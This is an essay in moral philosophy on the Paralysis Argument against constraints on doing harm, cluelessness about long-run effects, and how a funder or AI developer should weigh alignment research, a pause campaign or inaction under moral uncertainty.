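An engineer who refuses a safety job on moral grounds, even though someone less careful will take it, is relying on a constraint against harm. Most people accept some constraints of this kind. But once we count the long-run effects that Lenman described, the usual constraints seem to forbid a trip to the shops as well as a job at a frontier company. In *The Paralysis Argument* (a 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2021), MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts these constraints should do as little as possible for the rest of their life. They think this conclusion is absurd, and they use it to show that we must give up some part of our ordinary thinking about harm.

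### Harming, allowing harm and helping

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver rushing to the beach in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. The only quick route is a narrow track, and a person walking on it can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run over the walker, even though the five will drown.

Part of the explanation is the doctrine of doing and allowing, under which reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. In an example from Southan's *Summary* of the paper, knocking someone into a lake, where they drown, is worse than failing to rescue someone who got into the lake some other way.

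But the doctrine alone doesn't fully explain why the driver of the jeep must stop. As the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out, a driver who carries on also does something good by saving five people. The explanation also requires a harm–benefit asymmetry, under which reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to bring about an equal benefit. If a harm done counts k times as much as a benefit of the same size, the driver must stop only if k is more than 5.

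MacAskill and Mogensen hold that benefits, unlike harms, count about the same whether a person brings them about or merely lets them happen. They support this with a case in which the owner of the last vial of a drug can use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. If benefits a person brings about counted six times as much, saving the one would score 6 and giving up the vial would score 5, even though the five should clearly get the drug.

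### From a drive to the supermarket to paralysis

With these principles in place, the argument has six premises:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to bring about an equal benefit.
3. Reasons to bring about a benefit are no stronger than reasons to allow an equal one.
4. Almost any action causes many unforeseeable harms and benefits, and together these matter far more than its foreseeable effects.
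5. Nobody has more reason to expect such harms, or such benefits, after acting than after staying still.
6. Whatever follows from staying still is, as far as possible, something a person allows.

It follows that people should stay as still as they can.

Premise 4 relies on small delays changing who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives. A single drive to the supermarket may affect fewer days than that, but it still has a significant risk of altering a conception. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. If a trip to buy milk eventually replaces a thousand future motorists with a thousand others, about ten fatal crashes will happen that otherwise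 wouldn't have, and about ten others will be prevented.

Suppose each crash kills one person, and a harm done counts twice as much as a harm allowed or a benefit.

| | Deaths | Lives spared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10 done: −20 | 10 brought about: +10 | −10 |
| Stay still | 10 allowed: −10 | 10 allowed: +10 | 0 |

A consequentialist would give every death the same weight, so both rows would come to 0 and only the milk would make a difference. With the double weight, driving is worse by the equivalent of ten deaths, which a pint of milk cannot outweigh. With the weight of 6 needed to stop the jeep, the gap grows to 50. In general, the gap is N × (k − 1), where N is the expected number of deaths on each side and k is the weight.

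Under a constraint against harm, symmetrical effects still count, and the more of them there are, the stronger the case against acting. MacAskill and Mogensen think there could be thousands or even millions of them. Greaves's answer to simple cluelessness, that symmetrical effects drop out of the comparison, therefore doesn't help here.

The figures in the table are expected numbers, since the driver can't know what will happen. To apply constraints under uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen follow the philosopher Seth Lazar. They score each possible outcome by how strongly a person's moral reasons favour it, so an outcome in which the person kills someone scores worse than one in which they let someone die. They then average the scores, weighted by probability.

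MacAskill and Mogensen make the point without arithmetic in their main thought experiment. A sealed box holds the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of magic dice whose faces and numbers nobody knows. Anyone who shakes the box earns a dollar. If the total is below the average for those dice, the magic saves a life, and otherwise it kills someone. The faces are unknown so that nobody can tell which outcome is more likely. With two ordinary dice, 21 of the 36 possible rolls come to seven or more, so the gamble would be bad even for a consequentialist. People who accept constraints will presumably refuse to shake the box. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar.

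Doing something more worthwhile than shopping doesn't obviously help. Saving a child's life has a large foreseeable benefit, but it also makes the rescuer partly responsible for everything the child and the child's descendants go on to do. People can't escape the problem by shutting themselves in a bomb shelter in Utah either, because they would first have to buy it, stock it and travel there.

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had reached a similar result from chaos theory, in which tiny disturbances can grow into tornadoes. Even a hermit who does little but tend a garden will disturb the world more than a butterfly does. Nye concluded that constraints against harm would require people to waste away or kill themselves, and therefore that no such constraints exist. MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos a distraction, because chaotic systems can be quite stable on a large scale, and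 they base their own version of the argument on who is born.

### Whether distant harms are the driver's doing

Lenman thinks that conscientious people can ordinarily disregard consequences they couldn't have foreseen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no sensible way to separate these consequences from others. If only consequences that were certain to happen counted, reckless endangerment would be permissible. If consequences counted only above some fixed probability, say one in a million, people could press a button for a small reward when it had slightly less than that chance of killing someone. But they could also press it when it had the same chance of killing a million people, which is nearly one death in expectation. An acceptable probability has to depend on how bad the outcome would be, which means using weighted averages again.

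A more natural objection is that the future motorists, rather than the driver, do the killing. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing might not cover remote harms that are more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. If the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale, so refusing saves nobody. Intuitively, the trader should still refuse. The doctrine can explain this only if the killings would be partly the trader's doing, even though other people carry them out.

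But the trader knows what the weapons are for. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a closer comparison, in which a motorist cuts off another car without knowing that its driver is on the way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes late and goes somewhat differently. The delay helped cause everything that followed, but it would be odd to say that the motorist harmed the robber's victims. Perhaps the same is true of delaying a conception. This seems right if the same people suffer in the same way. It seems less clear if the delay means that the robber shoots one customer instead of another, and the deaths in the Paralysis Argument are of that kind.

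Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, describes a related case in which a driver hits a pedestrian. The accident also depended on the neighbour who delayed the driver with a chat, the doctor who had cured the driver's illness and the boss who wanted the pedestrian at work early, but none of these three seems to have done the harm. Unruh therefore limits the constraint to harms that are foreseeable or that follow directly from the action. But Unruh argues that the constraint would still cover the harms in the supermarket case under any plausible version of this limit, and doesn't use the limit to escape paralysis.

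Another possibility is that a long chain of causes is bound to contain a step that prevents the action from counting as doing harm. On some theories, a person does harm only if every step between the action and the harm meets a certain condition. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a stage magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. A volunteer knows only that pressing its button will leave the person in the middle of the front row dead. A volunteer who presses the button kills that person, even without knowing how the box works.

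Nye uses cases to argue against treating direct or identifiable victims as special. In one, someone can save five people either by shooting one innocent person or by sending robots to kill four others, whom a computer will pick from a database of everyone in the world. A constraint that protected only known victims would favour sending the robots. Nye finds it ridiculous to kill four people instead of one because nobody knows yet who the four are.

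One could also deny that the action has many victims. On one common account, an action harms people only if they would have been better off without it. People who owe their existence to the action generally don't meet this condition, so as its effects spread through the population, there should eventually be no one left for it to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many defenders of constraints reject this account. They add that the typical victim in their argument would have existed anyway and is hit by a motorist who wouldn't have. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the action. The doubling in Lenman's argument gives a similar figure, since one changed child becomes eight billion after about 33 generations, or roughly nine centuries. The objection shortens the period over which harms accumulate, but the harm from nine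 centuries of road accidents still outweighs the benefit of a pint of milk.

### When nobody is worse off in advance

Before the driver sets off, no particular person can complain that the trip makes their prospects worse. As far as anyone can tell, it is as likely to save them as to kill them, and the driver benefits by getting milk. If no one's prospects are worse, it seems that the driver could justify the trip to each person, almost as if they had all consented.

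MacAskill and Mogensen test this idea on an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose AI won't let it stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among patients than it would prevent. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and that over ten years the ambulance would save five patients and run over one pedestrian. Each resident's chance of dying in one of these ways would fall from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the ambulance would improve everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it, for the same reason that the jeep must stop.

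One reply is that the town would be using the AI to do what a human driver may not do. The paper answers that the purchase would be just as wrong if the law already required every vehicle to drive itself, or if the town wanted the ambulance because it was more efficient in other ways.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a more limited exemption. When behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the table, the drive's ten deaths would then count once each. Both rows would total 0, leaving the milk as the deciding consideration. The constraint would still apply at full strength to the jeep, because the walker on the track is plainly in more danger if the driver carries on.

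The exemption also covers buying the ambulance, which doesn't raise anyone's risk at the time of purchase either. It covers the Dice of Fortuna too, if everyone is equally likely to be the person killed or the person saved. Anyone who adopts Unruh's view has to accept these gambles or find a way they differ from a drive to the supermarket. For someone who already finds the ambulance acceptable, Unruh's view is the most promising way to avoid the argument's conclusion, since it explains why the supermarket case seems so unlike ordinary killing.

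The exemption is much less useful for AI interventions. Buying milk seems to raise nobody's risk because its unforeseeable effects are symmetrical. An alignment programme could make everyone alive safer or, by speeding up AI development, put them in more danger, and the funder has evidence for both. On some of the probability functions in the funder's representor, everyone's risk goes up, so the funder can't simply claim the exemption.

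### Intentions, stillness and parenthood

Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that defenders of constraints could rely on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harms that a person intends, as an end or as a means, from harms that the person merely foresees. If constraints apply only to intended harms, the driver can go shopping, because people who go shopping don't intend to kill anyone.

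But so can the driver of the jeep, since the walker's death does nothing to help the five. Chappell guesses that most defenders of constraints would find that hard to accept. Nye gives a worse example, in which five people are dying of organ failure. A rescuer can either take the organs of one healthy person or deliver a drug by driving over four people trapped in the road. A constraint that covers only intended harm forbids killing the one and allows killing the four.

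Chappell suspects that intuitions about constraints depend mostly on how vivid the harm is. People react strongly to a victim they can see or touch, and hardly at all to unknown people in the distant future. That would explain why the Paralysis Argument seems so strange. But if vividness isn't a good reason to give a harm extra weight, there is also reason to doubt the strong reaction to the walker on the track.

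Other objections concern premise 6, because staying still isn't always innocent. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Staying there seems to be killing. Bennett's theory extends this to other cases, since it holds that a person makes something happen if it depends on their behaving in one of a small minority of the ways open to them, and complete stillness is such a way. The exact future that follows from sitting still depends on sitting still, so it would be the sitter's doing as much as the future that follows from driving would be the driver's.

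MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on stillness even if no single event in it does. Suppose that staying still would lead to three deaths, and that every alternative would lead to two of the three, with each pair equally common. Each death would then occur under two-thirds of the alternatives, so no single death depends specifically on stillness, but all three together do. They aren't completely sure their argument implies that people should stay still. If it doesn't, they expect it to imply something nearly as bad, such as that people should give in to every impulse and never make a plan. Unruh adds that treating stillness as doing harm wouldn't let people live normally. Every option would then do harm, and people would presumably have to choose whichever did least, which would be extremely demanding in practice.

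The critic on the Forum doesn't believe in constraints, but thinks that people who do can resist the argument because it would also forbid having children, which sets off the same cascade of harms and benefits as delaying traffic. Most philosophers who accept constraints have concluded, after generations of debate, that having children is permissible. The critic infers that either the harm–benefit asymmetry must be weaker than MacAskill and Mogensen need, or the benefits of the average life must greatly outnumber the harms.

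The table shows why a high ratio of benefits to harms isn't enough. Suppose there are 30 benefits for every 10 harms. Driving then scores 30 − 20 = +10, but staying still scores 30 − 10 = +20, because the people who would otherwise have been born bring benefits too, so driving is still worse by 10. A high ratio helps only when an action adds benefits that staying still would not have brought, which may be true of having a child but isn't true of holding up traffic. This doesn't affect the appeal to what philosophers think about parenthood, but the critic grants that the appeal doesn't identify the mistake in the argument.

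### The exit that the authors prefer

The argument relies on a contrast between a modest foreseeable benefit and a vast number of unforeseeable effects. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that this contrast disappears when an action is meant to improve the far future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. Ordinary constraints allow a person to do harm if the benefits are large enough, and only the long-run future seems to offer benefits on that scale.

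The table's formula requires a project to bring about more than N × (k − 1) benefits that staying still would not. With a million unforeseeable deaths on each side and a weight of 6, that means more than five million lives. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, as Bostrom's estimate implies, a project reaches that threshold when it lowers the risk of extinction by one in two billion. Nye thought an ordinary life of generosity would not be enough, because someone who works hard in a well-paid career and gives the money to charities such as Oxfam might save hundreds or thousands of people but would unpredictably kill far more.

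So people who respect constraints end up living much as a consequentialist would want them to. In MacAskill and Mogensen's words, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." They recognise that few defenders of constraints will welcome this, since many reject consequentialism partly because it asks too much, though they never saw much merit in that complaint themselves.

Their exit rests on several assumptions, two of which Southan states explicitly:

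- A large enough benefit can outweigh the harm a person does. (Southan's first.)
- Working for the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce benefits that large. (Southan's second.) This requires some grounds for thinking that such work helps, which is exactly what the arguments from cluelessness deny.
- If the project prevents extinction, the happy lives that follow count as benefits. Someone who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy people would have to find a different project.
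- The future that the project preserves contains enough good. Its inhabitants will also harm one another, and by the argument's own premises those harms are partly the rescuer's doing. With a weight of 6, each extra harm needs more than six extra benefits of the same size to make up for it.
- Almost everything else the person does supports the project. Buying milk is fine if it keeps a pandemic researcher going, but a holiday needs a similar excuse.

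### Absolute constraints and small risks

Anyone whose constraints are absolute, meaning that no amount of good can justify breaking them, cannot escape the argument this way. Absolute constraints also raise problems in cases that don't involve the far future. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill an innocent person, and a skier who doesn't mean any harm is innocent, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier means harm before shooting?

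Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three answers to how likely a violation must be before a constraint forbids an act. If any chance is enough, the constraint forbids almost everything. Under an absolute duty to keep promises, for example, people could never do anything, because any action might break a promise they had forgotten. If the violation must be certain, the constraint will almost never apply. The third answer is a threshold, such as a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, above which the act is forbidden whatever its benefits.

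Risk thresholds give odd results when acts are combined. Suppose a constraint forbids any act with more than a 5% risk of breaking it, and two acts that would each do enormous good carry independent risks of 4%. Each is permissible whether or not the person performs the other. But performing both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one breaks the constraint is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%. Courts face the same problem on a larger scale. If a country convicted people only when their chance of innocence was at most 0.005%, a thousandth of the threshold, a million convictions could still be expected to punish up to 50 innocent people.

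A defender could answer that people should add up the risks of everything they do. Huemer replies that a juror who had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would then need stronger evidence to convict in a later trial than a new juror in that trial would.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), argue instead that constraints protect individual people, so the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. A court that convicts two people, each with a 4% chance of innocence, stays within the limit for each, even though the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%. The same reasoning would let the driver go shopping, because no particular future person faces more than a tiny risk from the trip.

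Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, both of which would save many more lives than they take. The soldier can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A threshold of 10% for each person forbids shooting but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

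Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the related proposal that people should ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This makes absolute constraints usable again, but the result depends on whether people apply the threshold to each act or to a whole life. Nye argues that over a whole life, merely staying alive is so likely to cause somebody's death that the risk passes any threshold.

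Huemer's own solution is to give constraints a finite weight. If breaking a constraint for certain counts as W against an act, a probability p of breaking it counts as p × W. A court can then convict on strong evidence, and a rescuer can shoot the skier if enough lives depend on it. But the same method produced the −10 for driving to the supermarket, where tiny chances of killing each of a great many people add up to ten expected deaths, each counted double.

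## What is left when both arguments are applied across moral views

A constraint with a finite weight permits the court to convict but still requires the driver to stay at home. A funder who thinks such a view might be correct must screen interventions against it, as well as against an impartial view whose representor is so wide that every intervention is incomparable with inaction. Neither MacAskill and Mogensen nor DiGiovanni combines the two arguments in this way, so the conclusions here are inferences from their premises rather than claims they make.

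### Three consequences of a two-view list

No intervention is better than inaction on both views, because the impartial view's representor always contains a probability function on which the intervention does worse. Refuting the Paralysis Argument alone would not change this, while refuting the argument from cluelessness would change it only for projects whose benefits are large enough to outweigh the constraint.

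The weaker form of the test (worse nowhere, better somewhere) also rejects every option when applied to each probability function separately. A funder might therefore apply it to whole moral views, and count an option as "not worse" on any view where it is incomparable with the alternative. This helps inaction more than it helps any intervention. Inaction passes the test because it is incomparable with intervening on the impartial view and better on the constraint view.

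Each argument alone leaves people something to do. Under maximality, an impartial altruist who can't compare any options may choose whichever they like. People bound by constraints can work for the long-run future, provided that this is, as Southan notes, a reliable way to produce enormous benefits. Together, the arguments seem to rule out both responses, because the constraint takes away the altruist's freedom to choose and cluelessness means that work for the long-run future can't be relied on to produce those benefits.

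### When the constraint view is clueless too

That last step has a gap. The earlier example was a project that unforeseeably prevents a million deaths and causes a million others. If the deaths it causes count 6 times as much, it starts 5 million lives behind doing nothing. On one probability function, the project also lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that is worth 10 million lives, so the project ends up 5 million ahead. On another function, it raises the risk by the same amount and ends up 15 million behind, even if the lost future lives get no extra weight.

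Staying still is therefore not better on every function. If maximality applies to the constraint view, as it does to the impartial view, the project is incomparable with staying still and so permissible. Buying milk is permissible too if, as Yim argued, everyday acts are also complex cases. An act is permissible whenever its net long-run effects could plausibly exceed the penalty for the harm it does, so cluelessness can also weaken the Paralysis Argument. If everything is incomparable on both views, inaction no longer comes out ahead on the weaker test.

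Defenders of constraints can reply with a variation on the jeep case. Suppose the driver knows that running over the walker will either save a million people or kill a million, and has no idea how to weigh these possibilities. Few people would say that the driver may go ahead on the grounds that the options are incomparable. Someone who does harm needs a justification, and the hope of enormous good doesn't provide one if nobody can say whether it outweighs the danger of enormous harm. On this account, a harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are large enough on every function.

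The combined argument against acting depends on this burden-of-proof rule, which is an extra premise. The rule seems right in the jeep case, but applying it to buying milk leads to the same absurdity that MacAskill and Mogensen use to argue against constraints.

The funder's three options show how much the rule matters. The table starts with the total-view scores for the alignment programme and the pause campaign, then adds long-run effects worth anything from −100 to +100. Each intervention also gets the same penalty of 10 as the drive to the supermarket.

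| Option | Impartial view | Constraint view | Constraint view with burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment programme | −99 to +102.5 | −109 to +92.5 | forbidden |
| Pause campaign | −101 to +103 | −111 to +93 | forbidden |
| Saving the money | 0 | 0 | permissible |

Neither intervention passes the strict test. If both views use maximality, the funder may choose any of the three options. Under the burden-of-proof rule, the funder may only save. Proving that the alignment programme's long-run effects are harmless would not change this. The programme's lowest score before those effects is +1, so they would have to add more than 9 on every function to outweigh the penalty.

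### Doing nothing while others build AI

Saving scores 0 because it is the baseline, which does not make it safe. If other people's AI systems have a 20% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths when a funder saves is 1.6 billion of the eight billion people now alive. On the impartial view, this total matters to the choice only if the funder can change it. On the constraint view, the funder allows these deaths, so each counts once rather than six times.

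However, the size of the danger matters to the way out of paralysis. MacAskill and Mogensen's way out relies on benefits to distant generations. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, thinks that arguing about such people is an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone by 2030. With eight billion lives at stake, a project needs to lower the risk by one in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points, to save 5 million people in expectation. That is a far larger reduction than the one in two billion needed when future lives count, but the funder would only have to judge the next few years, for which evidence is easier to get. Even that judgement is disputed for alignment research.

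Inaction also means different things for different people. For the funder, it means leaving the money where it is, which involves little activity, though the money may be in a broad share fund that owns part of the companies building AI. For a company halfway through training a model, inaction means finishing the training, and stopping is the intervention. On the impartial view, stopping can't be compared with carrying on, but a constraint against exposing people to danger favours stopping. Stopping therefore passes the weaker test for this company.

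The same may be true of an engineer who resigns. The engineer's next job will also change who is born, so the unforeseeable harms are much the same whether they stay or leave. The options differ mainly in the engineer's foreseeable contribution to a dangerous product. The weaker test therefore favours whichever option involves doing the least harm, which is inaction only for people who weren't already doing much harm.

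### Narrowing the constraint or striking it off

A funder could replace the paralysing constraint with one that counts only foreseeable harm. Whether the new constraint permits alignment research depends on what "foreseeable" means. In Greaves's sense, which requires a clear overall reason to expect an effect, nobody can foresee whether the research will speed up or slow down a catastrophe, so the constraint wouldn't forbid it. In the ordinary sense, people can foresee a danger if they have good evidence that it might happen. Alignment researchers have read the argument that their work speeds up AI companies, so the constraint might apply to them.

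The pause campaign is vulnerable in both senses if delaying AI would predictably delay medical treatments. A campaigner could answer that patients die because nobody has found a cure yet. But preventing someone else from finding one looks more like doing harm than failing to help.

Unruh's exemption in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* makes ordinary acts permissible again in a different way, but an AI intervention may not qualify for it. Either change to the constraint can stop inaction from coming out ahead in the weaker test, but neither can make an intervention pass the strict test, because the impartial view is still one of the moral views being considered.

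The funder could instead remove the constraint view from the list because it forbids everything. This begs the question if the only reason for removing it is that nothing passes while it stays. By the same reasoning, the funder could also remove the suffering-focused view because it rejects alignment research, and could keep removing views until something eventually passed.

A better reason for removing the view is that it forbids buying milk, so it is probably mistaken. People can judge this before they know what the view implies for a pause campaign. But this shows only that at least one of the view's premises is false. The funder should then replace the view with a repaired version rather than simply remove it, and the repaired version might still forbid some AI projects.

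Häggström argues that if developers needed the informed consent of everyone they put at risk, each person would have a veto, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would have stopped. He rejects the veto for large engineering projects but still requires democratic consent, which would need well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue. The AI companies don't have that consent either.

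Dropping the impartial view is harder to defend by appeal to common sense. People may have direct intuitions about whether buying milk is permissible, but DiGiovanni argues that nobody can directly perceive which of two acts has better total consequences. A strong feeling that alignment research must be better than nothing is therefore weak evidence against cluelessness.

### Letting other norms decide

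He himself responds to cluelessness by keeping the impartial view and relying on the norms that his argument does not undermine, such as honesty and compassion.

These norms needn't paralyse anyone. Honesty governs only what a person asserts, so a shopper doesn't violate it even though the trip may lead to the birth of people who tell lies. A constraint against harm covers more, because the arms trader case suggests that people can do harm through other people's choices. Compassion is safe as long as it responds to suffering that a person encounters or can identify. If it becomes a demand to reduce all suffering everywhere, it is impartial altruism again.

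These norms do little to help the funder choose, though. Honesty rules out a pause campaign that exaggerates the danger but not a truthful one, and it has no bearing on whether alignment research would be a better use of the money. Compassion supports bed nets more clearly than it supports any of the three options.

A person who gives weight to several moral views also needs a way to combine them. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone deciding whether to kick a puppy. An outraged onlooker might respond by working harder at an AI safety job, which might make extinction more or less likely. Suppose the person gives 90% weight to an impartial view on which the difference between kicking and not kicking runs from −100 to +100, and 10% to their conscience, on which kicking counts as −1. The weighted total runs from −90.1 to +89.9. Because the impartial view's range is so wide, the total could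 be negative or positive, so the decision is indeterminate even though the person's conscience is clearly against kicking.

Counting votes avoids this. The impartial view permits both acts and conscience permits only leaving the puppy alone, so leaving it alone gets 100% approval and kicking it gets 90%. But counting votes doesn't account for how much is at stake. Someone who is 51% confident that shrimp hardly matter would order a shrimp dish for a slightly nicer meal, however much shrimp matter on the views that make up the other 49%.

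DiGiovanni's proposal, metanormative bracketing, still takes stakes into account but leaves out the views that can't decide. Each view combines a moral theory with rules for forming beliefs and making decisions. To compare two acts, a person looks for the largest sets of views that, when combined, favor one act over the other. If all these sets favor the same act, the person chooses it. In the puppy case, conscience is the only view left, and it forbids the kick. With more than two options, the person first eliminates any option that another "covers", meaning that the other option beats it and everything it beats. The person then ranks the remaining options by how much they win or lose against each other.

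This justifies acting only if the remaining views favour acting. Suppose the funder gives 99% weight to the impartial view and 1% to a paralysing constraint. The impartial view drops out because it can't rank the options, and the constraint ranks saving above both the alignment programme and the pause campaign. The funder must then save because of a view it considers almost certainly false.

Adding compassion may not help. Suppose the funder could save a child's life and gives 90% weight to the impartial view, 9% to compassion and 1% to the constraint. Saving the child is worth +1 under compassion but −5 million under the constraint, because of the deaths that the child's descendants will cause. The weighted total of the two is 0.09 − 50,000, so the funder lets the child die.

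That calculation assumes that both views measure value in the same units. DiGiovanni rejects this assumption when longtermists use it to argue that their enormous numbers should outweigh everything else. A 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads rests on much better reasons than a 50% credence that AI will disempower humanity, and people should compare the reasons as well as the numbers. A funder could discount the 5 million in the same way. The weak point in that figure is the claim that the deaths are the rescuer's doing, rather than the number of deaths, since fatal accidents are statistically predictable.

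DiGiovanni tentatively expects the method to favour near-term causes, partly because he combines it with a rule for setting aside effects that can't be compared. He makes an exception for urgent choices that take little effort. If a friend on an AI company's safety team needs strategic advice, for example, he thinks people should give the advice favoured by whichever longtermist views they find plausible.

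### How finely to divide the views

The method's verdict can depend on how moral views are divided, a difficulty DiGiovanni acknowledges. Kuutti Lappalainen illustrated it with an engineer called Elena, who has found a dangerous flaw in a product and can leak it to the press or report it internally. She gives 60% weight to a slightly partial form of consequentialism and 40% to virtue ethics. If these count as two views, they disagree, and she may do either. But if she divides the first into impartial and partial consequentialism, and the second into a version that puts honesty first and one that puts loyalty first, only one of her options is permissible, though her values haven't changed.

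In an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, Ameenah proposed two repairs. The first is to group views only if they share real content, such as a moral theory or a decision rule, and to settle the grouping before looking at the choice. The second is to count a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate grouping. The ban on kicking puppies meets this standard. Ameenah argues that the case for near-term causes does not, because it treats longtermism as a single view with weak support, when some versions may have better support than others.

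Ameenah doesn't claim that longtermism wins, and admits that the stricter rule will leave more options incomparable. The requirement of shared content also doesn't determine a single correct division.

The stricter rule also affects constraints. Someone who treats ordinary morality as a single view will conclude that they should rescue a drowning child. If they divide it into a duty to help and a constraint against harm, millions of distant deaths may count against the rescue under the constraint. If both ways of dividing morality are legitimate, neither verdict counts. This removes the paralysing ban, along with the moral reason that was supposed to replace impartial altruism.

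### Ranking values instead of weighing them

Lappalainen's own proposal is lexical filtering, which doesn't use weights. A person ranks their values so that no amount of a lower one makes up for any loss of a higher one. They compare the options by the highest value and discard any that is worse than some alternative on every probability function. If several options remain, they compare them by the second value, and so on.

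Lappalainen gives an example with three unnamed options and two values. The table applies the example's numbers to the funder's choice, with long-run value first and respect for constraints second.

| Option | Long-run value on p | Long-run value on q | Respect for constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the money | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pause campaign | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Alignment programme | 1 | 1 | 0 |

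The funder prefers the programme to saving because it has greater long-run value. The campaign can't be compared with either option on long-run value, so the funder chooses by its constraints, which favour saving over the campaign and the campaign over the programme. These preferences form a cycle. If each switch lost half a unit of long-run value, the funder could make all three switches and end up with its original option, having lost 1.5 units on every function. Lappalainen's remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it.

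The numbers also illustrate a problem that Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, identifies in methods that use a second criterion when the first can't decide. With all three options available, the programme eliminates saving and the campaign then beats the programme on constraints, so the funder chooses the campaign. If the programme becomes unavailable, the funder chooses saving instead, even though saving was also available when it chose the campaign. Herlitz suggests limiting which second criteria are permissible.

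The circle arises only because the programme clearly beats saving on long-run value. If every pair of options is incomparable on that value, as the unawareness argument implies, the circle disappears and every decision depends on the second value alone. A funder who ranked constraints second, only as a tie-breaker, would then never fund anything that violated them.

Ranking compassion above the constraint would permit the funder to act. It would also permit the driver of the jeep to run over the one person on the track, if compassion favours saving the five on the beach. A ranking that prevents paralysis can therefore stop the constraint from forbidding anything in the cases that made people believe in it.

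### An AI developer and a safety researcher

AI developers may put everyone at risk without asking them. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had stronger reasons for restraint over the planned release of GPT-5 than the driver has, because nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake, and Altman had asked hardly any of them for permission. Häggström accepts that an AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes.

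Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people impose deadly risks on each other all the time. A driver may hit someone on the way to work, and a person with the flu may pass it on in conversation. Anyone who condemned AI development merely for putting others at risk would have to condemn driving and conversation too, so the argument must depend on how large the risk is.

Häggström agrees that the size of the risk matters, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development would be acceptable, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity's chance of having survived would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. He puts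 the current risk well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

A developer that releases a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone causes 80 million deaths in expectation. If a constraint counts harms six times as much as benefits, the model would have to do more good than saving 480 million lives. A safety researcher might publish a method that changes the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, but nobody can determine whether the method causes or prevents them. The burden-of-proof rule forbids both the release and the publication. A constraint that forbids only acts with more than a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would rule out the release and allow the publication, but a thousand such papers could together add as much risk as the model.

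The developer might answer that rivals would release a similar model anyway. The arms trader case suggests that this does not excuse violating a constraint. The answer is a better defence under the impartial view, where only the difference the release makes matters.

People who do safety work inside a developer fall between the two cases. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the decision to take a job helping to design Claude's character. Carlsmith sees a double-digit chance that frontier AI will destroy or disempower humanity, tentatively considers Anthropic a net good, and gives most weight to the difference that one more person in that job would make. This reasoning fits an impartial view. On a constraint view, it matters whether designing the model's character helps expose people to the danger or only makes someone else's dangerous project safer.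 The company needs a well-behaved character to sell the model, which suggests the former. An outside evaluator who tests the same model takes less part in building it, though the company may cite a good result as a reason to release it.

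## Acting on a best guess instead

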